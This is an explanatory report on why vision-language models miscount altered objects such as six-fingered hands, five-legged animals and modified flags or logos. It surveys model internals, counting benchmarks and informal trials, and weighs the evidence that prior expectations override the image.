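# Why vision-language models miscount what they recognise: the six-fingered hand and the effect of context on counting lines

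## How a vision-language model produces a count

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Such models draw on a great deal of written knowledge, and most can explain polydactyly, the condition of being born with extra fingers or toes. Yet when a user uploads a picture of a six-fingered hand and asks how many fingers it has, the model often answers "five". *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an X-ray of a hand with six fingers. A competent radiologist reports the sixth finger, while a model may report the five that hands normally have.

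A model with strong general ability can still miscount. In August 2026, *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, described Anthropic's Claude Fable miscounting the fingers on a six-fingered hand a few weeks after the same model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. One reader who tried the picture got the right number. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's equivalent page, which covers GPT-6 Astra, both warn that object counts may be only approximate.

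### From picture to word

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides a typical model into an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, or patches, and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then mix information from the other vectors into each one, so the vector for a fingertip also carries something about the hand around it. The tutorial *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the result as a grid of vectors that hold both local detail and global structure. The projector converts these vectors to the format the language model uses for words, producing visual tokens that each stand for a patch of the image. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL adds these to the language model's input like the vector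 for any other token.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3, whose weights anyone can download, processes an image. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. It then averages these down to a 16 by 16 grid of 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels across. Researchers disagree about how much information about a finger survives the averaging. The closed models Claude and GPT-6 Astra also work in patches, which are 28 and 32 pixels wide respectively.

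The language model receives one sequence, with the visual tokens first and the question after them. It has a stack of layers (34 in the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3). At every layer, each position in the sequence holds a vector, and components called attention heads carry information between positions. In most current models, a word or visual token cannot draw on text that comes after it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the visual tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. The vectors for a hand are the same whether the user asks about the number of fingers or the colour of the nails. Any processing specific to the question has to happen later in the sequence, using what the visual tokens already contain. The result has to reach the last position of the prompt, called the answer position, because the model predicts its first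 word from there.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced a count along this route in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. They made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. They ran the model on one picture while overwriting some of its internal vectors with those from the other. If the answer switched to the other picture's number, the overwritten positions had been carrying the count. Before layer 15, those positions were the visual tokens. Between layers 15 and 22, the information moved to the answer position, and overwriting that position had its greatest effect at layer 23. The right number began to appear among the ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26, and became the most likely only in layers 27 and 28.

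The model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the text so far. This basic design doesn't treat number words specially, so the model chooses between "five" and "six" the same way it chooses between "red" and "blue". If it picks the most likely word, it will choose "five" over "six" whenever "five" has the higher score, whatever the reason for that score.

### Two sources for one answer

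Part of that score comes from the picture and part from training. Developers train the language model on an enormous body of text in which hands have five fingers, and then on pictures with captions and questions, in which hands nearly always have five as well. This training gives the model a semantic prior, which is an expectation about a kind of thing that is in place before the model receives a picture.

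Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, estimate the prior separately by measuring the log-probability that the model gives each possible answer *y* with the image present, *s_I(y)*, and with the image removed, *s_P(y)*. For example, when the model is asked how many heads an ordinary dog has, "one" scores highest with or without the picture. When the picture shows a two-headed dog, the image supports "two", but the text-only score still favours "one", and the model answers "one". In tests on Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, wrong answers about such pictures tended to be the candidate that scored highest without the image, especially for counting questions. The text-only score is a stand-in for the prior, since removing the picture also changes the task, but it does indicate which wrong answers are more likely.

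Ordinary photographs can't show whether a count comes from the picture or from the prior, because on a normal hand both support five. A model would score 100% whether it counted the fingers or recognised a hand and gave the usual number. Chen and Hu's *CDH-Bench* paper criticises most standard benchmarks on these grounds, since their images mostly agree with common sense. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall? (2026)* reports something similar for optical illusions, where many models kept the same answer after the picture had changed.

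The remedy is to use counterfactual images, which are pictures of familiar things altered so that the usual answer is wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of them for *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. For the animal pictures, they had an image generator draw well-known animals and add one leg to each. They then selected by hand the pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Other parts of the set used shoe and car logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

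Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of spring 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five got every question right on a set of unaltered images. On the altered set, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and their bias rate, the share of all answers that match the usual but wrong number, averaged 75.70%. The optical illusions raised the average accuracy, because the models scored 50.87% on them, about what guessing would give. On animal legs alone, they were right 2.12% of the time.

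In *CDH-Bench*, Chen and colleagues measure the commonsense collapse rate, which is the share of wrong answers that give the usual count. It is easy to confuse with the bias rate, which is the share of all answers that give the usual count. If a model gives 100 answers about six-fingered hands, of which 20 are "six", 60 are "five" and 20 are some other number, the bias rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and the commonsense collapse rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

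A strong prior does not always override the image. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects in pictures and asked three smaller open models questions like "What color is this strawberry?" The models named the false colour more than 80% of the time, almost as often as they named the true colour in ordinary pictures. The comparison with Vo and colleagues' 2% is loose because the models and images differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something about counting makes the image influence the answer less.

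*CDH-Bench* pairs each counterfactual image with an ordinary one that is otherwise as similar as possible. It argues that a model which gets the ordinary image right and the counterfactual one wrong has most likely let its prior override what it perceived. But a model can get the ordinary image right without counting. If its visual tokens never registered how many fingers were on either hand, it could still produce the same pair of answers by giving the usual number both times. The method therefore establishes that the errors run towards the expected number, but leaves open whether the network ever registered the sixth finger.

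### What exact counting takes

Recognising a hand and counting its fingers are different tasks. Vo and colleagues say that exact counting requires locating the relevant items and keeping a running total. The items also have to stay separate, so that two touching fingers are not counted as one and no finger is counted twice. People often do this by pointing. A thinking model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, can do something similar by listing the fingers one at a time. A model that replies with only a number has to do all of this in one pass through its layers.

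The alternative is to estimate at a glance. People can tell the size of a very small set immediately and almost without error, which psychologists call subitizing, but they give rougher figures for larger sets. Che and colleagues found a similar profile in models. On pictures of one to ten black dots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact number 76.12% of the time and came within one of it 96.21% of the time. When the researchers plotted the model's internal states, pictures of one, two, three and four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. So this model may have trouble telling five from six even when the picture contains only dots. A vague estimate would also give the prior more influence. If the image supports "five or six", even a mild expectation of five is enough to make the model answer five.

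Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, divide counting slightly differently, into three steps: telling the items apart, sensing the amount, and attaching the right number word to it. They showed that the last step can fail even when the first two work. To do this, they trained a very small model from scratch to count black stones on Go boards that also held white stones as a distraction. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but the pictures it was trained on never showed more than 49 stones to count.

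The model's accuracy fell from 100% to zero on boards with 50 or more stones, although it could still count 99 characters in text. Pang and colleagues then used a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test what information is present there. Their probe classified each board position by whether the encoder's output showed a black stone there, and the total matched the true number of stones up to 120. The model could also compare a board with a string of characters and identify whether they held equal amounts, with more than 70% accuracy between 50 and 99, a range in which it never gave the correct count. When the researchers masked the vectors of a few stones on boards within the model's training range, the stated count fell by exactly the number masked, so the answer depended on the encoder's information about individual stones.

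How far this carries over to hands is uncertain. Each stone was exactly the size of one patch, so the stones were about as easy to separate as they could be, whereas fingers overlap, bend and straddle patches. Che and colleagues distrust any probing on such simple pictures, noting that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy on them before the model has processed the input.

### Where a count can fail

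Judging by the output alone, one wrong "five" is like another. Inside the network there are three stages at which the count can go wrong:

1. The detail is not encoded. The visual tokens for a six-fingered hand do not differ from those for a five-fingered hand in any way the language model could pick up.
2. The detail is encoded but not used. The visual tokens contain the sixth finger, but it has no effect on the number the network arrives at.
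3. The detail is used but not reported. The network arrives at six, a probe can read six at the answer position, and the word that comes out is still "five".

Each case needs a different fix. A better encoder or a sharper image would help in the first case but do little in the third.

Veikherman and colleagues tested models with questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. They estimated that the evidence for the right answer was present inside the network in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. These shares may well be too high for fingers, because a single region of the image can reveal an object's colour, material or shape, while a count requires several regions to stay distinct.

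A different task also shows the distinction between the second and third stages. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) gave models two images and asked which of four marked places in the second matched a marked place in the first. When the match was an exact copy of a shape, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe at the answer position recovered the right choice 64% of the time. The result of the comparison had reached the answer position, but the output did not fully reflect it. When the match was between corresponding parts of different objects of the same kind, the probe at the answer position did no better than the model's own answers. Reading the visual tokens directly did better by 16.3 percentage points, so the information was present in those tokens but did not reach the answer position.

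In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) made similar distinctions with a cruder test, in which they replaced the picture with a black rectangle and asked the question anyway. Across 9,000 pairings of nine open models with questions, the model failed to detect the blank in 5.6%. In 18.6% it detected the blank, but the probabilities of the answer barely changed. In 28.1% the probabilities changed and the model still gave a made-up answer, and in the remaining 47.8% it declined to answer or pointed out that the image was blank. A missing picture is far easier to detect than an extra finger, but the results do show that the stages can fail separately.

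Evidence from inside a network needs careful interpretation because information can be readable there without affecting the output. *Encoded but Disconnected (2026)* reports that in three models the right answer was often readable in the middle layers when the output was wrong, and that transplanting those layers' activity from one image's run into another's did not change the final answers. Attention is even weaker evidence, because a model can attend to the relevant hand without resolving how many fingers it has. *Seeing but Not Believing (2025)* found that the deeper layers attend strongly to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong.

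Researchers have four possible explanations for a miscount. The first is that the visual tokens encode the sixth finger, but the model's prior for hands still makes "five" more likely than "six". The second is that the visual tokens encode a hand but not its number of fingers, so the model falls back on the prior. The third is that recognised content elsewhere in the image or prompt shifts an answer it has no bearing on, an effect called contamination in this report. For example, a hand drawn beside a row of six lines might pull the count of the lines towards five. The fourth is that the network represents the right number internally but outputs another.

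More than one of the four explanations can be true at once. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) attributed a six-finger error in Gemma 3 partly to an encoder that overemphasises the general idea of a hand and partly to later circuits that amplify it. All four explanations predict the answer "five" for a six-fingered hand, so a high bias rate cannot be used to distinguish between them.

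## What models answer when shown a six-fingered hand

### One picture, a year apart

In August 2025 Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, showed a picture of a six-fingered hand to three leading models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in its "Deep Thinking" mode) and asked how many fingers it had. He reported that the question made them hallucinate. DataFunTalk's *When AI Sees Six Fingers* described similar results from informal trials around that time, after the release of xAI's Grok 4. In those trials, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 kept answering "five", while Claude 4 was occasionally right.

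Reeves used the same picture again a year later. By then, AGI Friday reported, GPT and Gemini counted the fingers without trouble, and Claude Fable did not. Readers tried the picture for themselves and the results diverged. One found that Fable 5 gave the right number at every effort level, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Reeves then opened a series of private browser windows, so that no earlier conversation could influence the answer, and posted the results in AGI Friday's comments:

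| Model (August 2026) | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Fable | 0 | 3 |

OpenAI's Sol returned an error message in a private window. In an ordinary window, three times in a row, it answered wrongly and then corrected itself when asked to count systematically. The same request did not help the Claude models that had started with a wrong answer. In one long chat that already contained several wrong answers, even Opus answered five.

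Thirteen answers from four Claude models support only limited conclusions. Fable's three errors don't show that it always fails on this picture, because a model that is right 63% of the time will still get three in a row wrong about one time in twenty. A model that is right only 47% of the time will also sometimes get four in a row right. The difference between the models is better supported than any single model's success rate. If all four had been equally likely to answer correctly, the chance of every right answer coming from Opus would have been 1 in 715.

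The other reader's success with Fable is harder to explain. It could be luck, since nobody ran many trials. The two people may also have worded the question differently or uploaded different copies of the picture, and resizing a picture changes how the fingers are divided among the patches that the encoder processes. Reeves said the inconsistency baffled him.

Opus 5 gave another reader more than a number. It described five upright fingers and a thumb, and placed the extra finger between the two tallest and the short one on the right. Anyone with the picture can check that description, whereas a model can answer "six" without counting the fingers. The six-fingered hand is a well-known flaw of AI-generated images, and this picture had been public for a year when GPT and Gemini began to get it right. Nobody in the thread reported showing the models a matching five-fingered hand, so the trials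 can't rule out that a model answers "six" because a question about fingers looks like a trick.

### Matched pairs of pictures

The benchmark *CDH-Bench*, which Chen and colleagues released in March 2026, includes the missing comparison in its 300 pairs of altered and normal pictures. The pairs are divided equally among counts, relations between things (mice hunting cats, for example) and attributes such as colour. The counting pairs cover human body parts, animal parts and everyday objects.

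Image generators also have priors, so they tend to draw five fingers when asked for six. To get around this, the researchers wrote prompts that stated exact numbers and listed parts from left to right. They kept the pose, background and style of the normal and altered pictures as close as they could. People then checked that the oddity in the altered picture was unambiguous and central, and that the normal picture had nothing unusual in it.

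The models saw each picture separately, without its partner, and answered two questions about it. The first was a yes/no question that named the usual and altered counts, such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The second was multiple choice, with the altered count, the usual count and two other numbers in random order. Both pictures in a pair came with the same questions, so a difference in the answers could not come from the wording. Each model gave 1,200 answers in total (300 pairs × 2 pictures × 2 questions).

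A test needs normal pictures as much as altered ones. *CounterCount* (2026), a benchmark of altered legs, tails and wings, has a qualification trial of four ordinary pictures and six altered ones, including a three-legged cat and a three-winged pigeon. Always giving the usual number would score four out of ten.

Chen and colleagues compare the two kinds of picture with an accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = accuracy on normal pictures − accuracy on altered pictures

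They also divide this drop by the accuracy on normal pictures to find what proportion of its ordinary ability a model loses. Their commonsense collapse rate is the share of wrong answers that give the usual count, calculated from the multiple-choice answers to altered pictures. OpenAI's gpt-5.4, for instance, got 52 of the 100 altered counting pictures wrong in the multiple-choice form and chose the usual count in 28 of those, so its collapse rate was 28/52, or 54%.

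These are the counting scores of all eight models in the main comparison, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model (tested by March 2026) | Yes/no, altered | Yes/no, normal | Multiple choice, altered | Multiple choice, normal | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 96 | 87 | 79 | 80 | 43 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview | 94 | 93 | 69 | 94 | 58 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 81 | 92 | 65 | 76 | 74 |
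| doubao-seed-1.8 | 80 | 93 | 71 | 88 | 66 |
| qwen3.5-plus | 78 | 97 | 75 | 96 | 67 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 76 | 99 | 47 | 93 | 79 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 65 | 95 | 43 | 91 | 67 |
| gpt-5.4 | 61 | 97 | 48 | 90 | 54 |

These models did much better than the five that Vo and colleagues had tested a year earlier, which counted the legs of altered animals correctly 2% of the time. But the two tests are not equivalent. Vo and colleagues' models had to produce a number themselves, while a question that mentions six wings introduces six as a possibility. Guessing also scores 50% on a yes/no question and 25% on a multiple-choice one, which accounts for some of the difference between the two halves of the table.

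The models that differ most in the yes/no columns are gpt-5.4, which scores 61% on altered pictures and 97% on normal ones, and gemini-3.1-pro-preview, which scores 96% and 87%. Gemini's accuracy drop is −9 points because it does better on the altered pictures. Chen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of better vision. In the examples they print, the right answer is "yes" for the normal picture and "no" for the altered one, so a model that tends to say "no" whenever something seems off will score higher on the altered pictures and lower on the normal ones.

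Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a model tells altered pictures from normal ones, from criterion, which is how far its answers lean towards one of them. If *H* is the share of altered pictures that get a "no", *F* is the share of normal pictures that get a "no", and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

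sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Gemini has *H* = 0.96 and *F* = 0.13, which gives a sensitivity of 2.9 and a criterion of −0.3, a slight lean towards "no". gpt-5.4 has *H* = 0.61 and *F* = 0.03, which gives a sensitivity of 2.2 and a criterion of 0.8, a considerable lean towards "yes". With the same sensitivities and no lean, Gemini would score about 92% on both normal and altered pictures, and gpt-5.4 about 86%. On the theory's usual assumptions, then, most of the 35-point gap on altered pictures comes from the models' different leans, and gpt-5.4 distinguishes normal from altered counts better than its 61% score on those pictures suggests.

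Gpt-5.4's lean toward "yes" may reflect its prior, since "yes" stands for the usual count, but a model that tends to agree with whatever a question proposes would show the same lean. The multiple-choice form avoids this problem, and there kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5.4 still chose the usual count more often than chance would predict. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would choose it a third of the time. Kimi-k2.5 chose it in 42 of its 53 errors, compared with about 18 expected by chance, and gpt-5.4 in 28 of 52, compared with about 17. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview chose it in 9 of 21, which is too close to the expected 7 to show a bias.

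None of these figures measures finger counting alone, because hands are only part of the counting set. Chen and colleagues do report that human body parts were gpt-5.4's weakest subcategory in both forms of the test. They also list counting biological parts among the hardest cases across the benchmark, along with unusual physical states and reversed causes.

They also print one pair of finger pictures with the full answers. In the normal picture a person holds up two ordinary hands, and in the altered one the right hand has six fingers. Five versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering were each asked whether both hands had five fingers "and not the left hand with 5 fingers and right hand with 6". All five answered yes for both pictures.

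The multiple-choice question for the same pair was "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" This is a poor question for the normal picture, where the right option is that both hands have five fingers and nothing is unusual. Four of the five models got the normal picture wrong. Only the 32-billion-parameter version got the altered picture right, but it chose the same option, five fingers on the left and six on the right, for the normal picture too, so its correct answer is not evidence that it detected the extra finger. If other pairs in the benchmark have questions like this one, some of the errors on normal pictures reflect the wording.

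### Real anatomy

Models may fail on generated pictures because the images are strange in other ways. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using real medical images of rare anatomy. Polydactyly occurs in roughly one in 800 to one in 2,700 births, so public archives contain photographs and X-rays of it. The benchmark's 100 atypical and 100 typical images include CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. Its 34 questions, such as how many kidneys are visible, need little medical knowledge. The researchers removed any markings that gave the answer away.

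The first version of the study, from December 2025, covers 22 models from that year. On average, they correctly answered 74% of the questions about typical anatomy and 29% of those about atypical anatomy. GPT-5 did best on the atypical images, with 43% correct, compared with 80% on typical ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 81% to 26%. When a patient had more than five fingers on a hand, the models answered "five" in 80% of cases. When a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, they reported two separate kidneys in 95% of cases.

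A 2026 revision with 25 models changes these figures only slightly. Average accuracy is 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy, and models answer "five" in 74% of the polydactyly cases.

Between 65% and 95% of each model's errors on atypical images matched typical anatomy in the first version, and between 41% and 95% in the revision. These shares look like *CDH-Bench*'s collapse rate, but they are harder to interpret because some of the questions have only two sensible answers. One asks which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The atypical patients have it on the right, so any model that gets the side wrong gives the typical answer. This objection doesn't apply to fingers, where a model could also have answered four or seven. The weakness of the finger result is that the question about fingers or toes has just 14 atypical images, and testing many models on each image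 doesn't make up for having so few.

Mayer and colleagues checked for other possible causes of the gap. The two sets of images were similar in quality, and the gap persisted when they degraded every image in three steps, lowering resolution and contrast and adding noise. It also appeared in all five repeated runs of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which is much stronger evidence than a few answers in a browser window. GPT-5 got every atypical image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions, but many questions have only a few images, so a score of zero on one of them is less striking than it sounds.

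High scores on typical anatomy did not reliably predict high scores on atypical anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on typical images of any model in the first version, 90%, but scored 25% on atypical ones. A narrow gap between the two scores can also mislead. Google's small Gemma 3 4B had a gap of only 7 points because it was right about just 44% of the typical images.

Size made almost no difference within the one family where the researchers could compare it. They ran five Qwen3-VL models on the same images:

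| Qwen3-VL model | Typical anatomy | Atypical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 71.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 billion | 72.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 83.0% | 27.1% |
| 30 billion | 77.9% | 22.0% |
| 235 billion | 78.0% | 25.9% |

The atypical scores do not rise steadily with model size, and their 95% confidence intervals all overlap. The two largest models use only some of their parameters for each token (22 billion in the largest), so the range of active sizes is narrower than the model names suggest. *CDH-Bench*, which used generated pictures and suggested answers, did find some improvement with size in the same model family.

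In one of two further experiments, the researchers asked ten models whether they could see anything atypical in an image, a question that invites them to look for an anomaly. Most of the models said yes for the majority of both typical and atypical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, named the relevant anomaly in only 34% of the atypical images it flagged. Some of the typical images may have contained unrelated findings, but a model that flags nearly every image is not detecting extra fingers.

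The other experiment turned 70 of the images into questions about what a doctor should do. One showed an ultrasound of a multiple pregnancy and asked whether one resuscitation team for newborns was enough for the delivery. The cautious choice was correct for the atypical images and wrong for the typical ones. GPT-5 now got 89% of the atypical images right and 23% of the typical ones, reversing the original gap, although its ability to recognise rare anatomy had presumably not changed. Mayer and colleagues concluded from the written reasoning that models were defaulting to the cautious option, much as they default to the usual number when asked for a count. A model's accuracy on unusual images can therefore rise sharply without the model getting better at detecting what is unusual.

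### The models of late 2026

Image understanding has improved since most of these tests. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of the previous year could not, but that their geometric reasoning was only about as good as young children's.

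The most recent controlled evidence on counting comes from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions. The researchers kept a question only if three people answered it correctly and it could not be answered without the picture. The second rule would tend to exclude a question about an ordinary hand, since "five" is the obvious guess, but a question about a six-fingered hand could pass. They gave each of eight models three attempts at every question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

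Even on that generous measure, GPT-6 Astra solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, the best result of the eight models. ByteDance's Seed-Evolving solved 26.0%, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max 22.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.7%. Astra scored 83.4% on the questions about fine-grained differences, so its trouble with counting did not reflect a general weakness with visual detail.

These percentages don't show how often the models miscount in ordinary use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models found easy, which lowers every score. The counting questions are also not specifically about fingers or altered objects. One example in the paper asks how many eggs three trays can hold, and a model could get that wrong without being misled by an expectation about the answer.

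None of the eight models is from Anthropic or Google, and there appears to be no published controlled test of finger counting for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The latest finger-counting results are from the August 2026 trials in AGI Friday, three months before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

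## The view that expectation outweighs the image

The first of the four explanations is that the visual tokens contain the sixth finger, but the model's expectation of five is so strong that "five" still gets the higher score. Vo and colleagues make the best-known case for this view in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (ICLR 2026). They argue that models recognise a familiar subject, recall its usual number and rarely count what is in the picture.

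### Answering without the picture

The idea goes back about ten years, to the first neural networks for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about photographs. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a network that received only the questions got 17.15% of them right, and the best version that also received the photographs got 19.43%. People who guessed without the photographs got 7.86%, presumably because they had not learned which answers were common in that collection. *VQA* (2015) pointed out that "yellow" is a safe answer to "What color is the banana?" whatever the photograph shows. It also found that information about the overall scene did not help with "how many" questions.

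Counting questions were especially easy to guess without looking at the image. In the first VQA dataset, 31% of the answers to "how many" questions were "2", according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019). *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) called the models of the time "stubborn" because they kept the same answer when the image changed. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reported that a network without the image scored 33.70% on questions with a number as the answer, while a similar network with the image scored 33.87%. When the questions were divided differently, so that the common answers in training were no longer the common answers in the test, the score of the network with the image fell to 11.40%.

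Those networks learned to answer "2" to "how many" questions, whatever the object was. In Vo and colleagues' account, the expected number depends on the subject: five fingers for a hand, four legs for a dog, three stripes for the Adidas logo. Recognising the subject in the picture seems to be enough to produce this expectation, even if the question doesn't name it. When *CounterCount* replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" in its questions, accuracy hardly changed.

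### How VLMBias works

Vo and colleagues call their set of altered pictures VLMBias. They designed it partly in response to earlier tests whose questions included the expectation, such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" for a picture in which the cat is smaller. The wording of such a question could cause a wrong answer. VLMBias uses neutral descriptions instead, such as "this animal" for a puma and "stylized curves" for the Nike swoosh. Each counting question has two versions, one that uses "how many" and one that begins with "count".

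Naming the subject, for example by writing "the left Nike shoe", lowered the average accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini from 18.42% to 13.67%. For chess pieces it fell from 26.56% to 9.03%. For animal legs it stayed at 0.09%, which could hardly fall further.

Gemini 2.0 Flash made four attempts to add a leg in the middle of the animal's body in each leg picture, and the researchers rejected any result that did not have exactly one extra leg. They edited the drawing code of 20 national flags to add or remove one star or stripe. They removed or swapped one piece in the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess), and added or removed one row or column on chess, xiangqi, Go and sudoku boards. Each picture comes in three sizes, and the full set, including the illusions and grids, has 1,392 images.

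The logos have extra parts, such as a fourth Adidas stripe or a fifth Audi ring. In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, counted the four stripes correctly when the logo was on a white background. The researchers therefore made the task harder by placing the logos on cars and athletes' shoes, and the logo scores come from these harder images.

Before the main test, the researchers checked that the models knew the subjects by showing each model 66 unaltered pictures. For the counting subjects, they asked what the thing was and how many of the relevant parts it had. All five models answered every question correctly. This check was needed because a model could later answer "three" from memory only if it already knew that the Adidas logo has three stripes.

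### What the models answered

These are the five models' averages for the familiar kinds of subject. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Altered pictures (2025 models) | Accuracy | Bias rate | Share of errors giving the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% | 94.14% | 96% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% | 99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% | 98% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% | 92% |
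| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% | 96% |

The overall averages of 17.05% accuracy and a 75.70% bias rate include the illusions and the grids. The illusion scores mix altered pictures with unaltered ones, and the grids have no famous original for a model to remember. Without those two parts, the average accuracy is 9.2% and the average bias rate is 87.5%, so answers about familiar subjects followed the usual number more closely than the overall averages suggest.

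The models' errors ran towards the usual number, whether the image showed too many items or too few. They answered "four" for a five-legged dog. All five models answered 12 for a European Union flag with 11 stars instead of 12, and 13 for United States flags with 12 and 14 stripes. If the models were miscounting because they overlooked things, that could explain the answers that were too low, but not the ones that were too high.

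*CounterCount* found the same thing in a larger set of 554 pairs of pictures. Models gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed and for 22–36% of those with parts added. Overlooking an extra part therefore can't explain all of these errors. They are still compatible with the view that the visual tokens encode only "EU flag" or "dog" and the model fills in the number from memory.

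The chess results also suggest that the size of the number was not the main difficulty. Counting 31 pieces ought to be harder than counting five legs, yet the models did much better on chess. GPT-5, which the researchers tested later in 2025, scored 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animal legs. This may be because the expectation about legs is stronger, or because chess pieces sit on separate squares, whereas a leg in the middle of a dog's body sits close to the others and may overlap them.

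### The yes/no check

Vo and colleagues also asked a yes/no question about each picture, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The five models answered correctly for every original picture and for 25.11% of the altered ones, where scores ranged from 20.63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 29.61% for o4-mini. The researchers conclude that the models could not tell the altered subjects from the real ones.

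That conclusion is a little too strong. A model that could not tell the altered pictures from the originals would say "no" equally often to both, but these models said "no" to a quarter of the altered pictures and to none of the originals. In signal detection theory, this means they had some sensitivity and a criterion strongly biased towards "yes". Part of that bias may be a general tendency to agree, as with gpt-5.4 on *CDH-Bench*. *CounterCount* leaves out yes/no questions for this reason.

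The questions about logos and flags are also less clear-cut than the one about legs. For a shoe with four stripes, the question was whether the logos were Adidas logos, and the correct answer was "no". Someone who counted all four stripes might still say "yes", meaning that the logo was obviously based on the Adidas one. The 25.11% average covers every part of VLMBias, so it doesn't measure counting alone.

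### Later models and other tests

All of these scores come from models now more than a year old. GPT-5 averaged 30.72% across the seven parts of VLMBias and Grok 4 averaged 17.71%, so not all of the newer 2025 models improved. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) repeated the leg and star questions on the open models Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL and found similar results.

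The revised version of *CounterCount* gives more recent figures for 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly with reasoning switched off. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Across the 16 models, 77% of the errors on altered pictures were the usual count, compared with about a third if the models had picked wrong options at random. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also reports that errors on altered pictures systematically follow the usual answer, in a set that covers clothing and medical images as well as counting.

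If stored knowledge causes the errors, a model with more of it might make more errors. Vo and colleagues found some support for this in two families of open models. The bias rate rose from 52.56% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 67.94% in the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 58.96% in the small version of Mistral's Pixtral to 72.31% in the large one. In *CounterCount*, however, larger models were less biased in every open family except Gemma 3. The two results need not conflict, because a larger model can have a stronger expectation and also extract more from the picture, and which of these increases faster could differ between families.

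### When "five" is the reasonable answer

The word "biased" suggests a fault, but relying on expectations is often sensible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work out when:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

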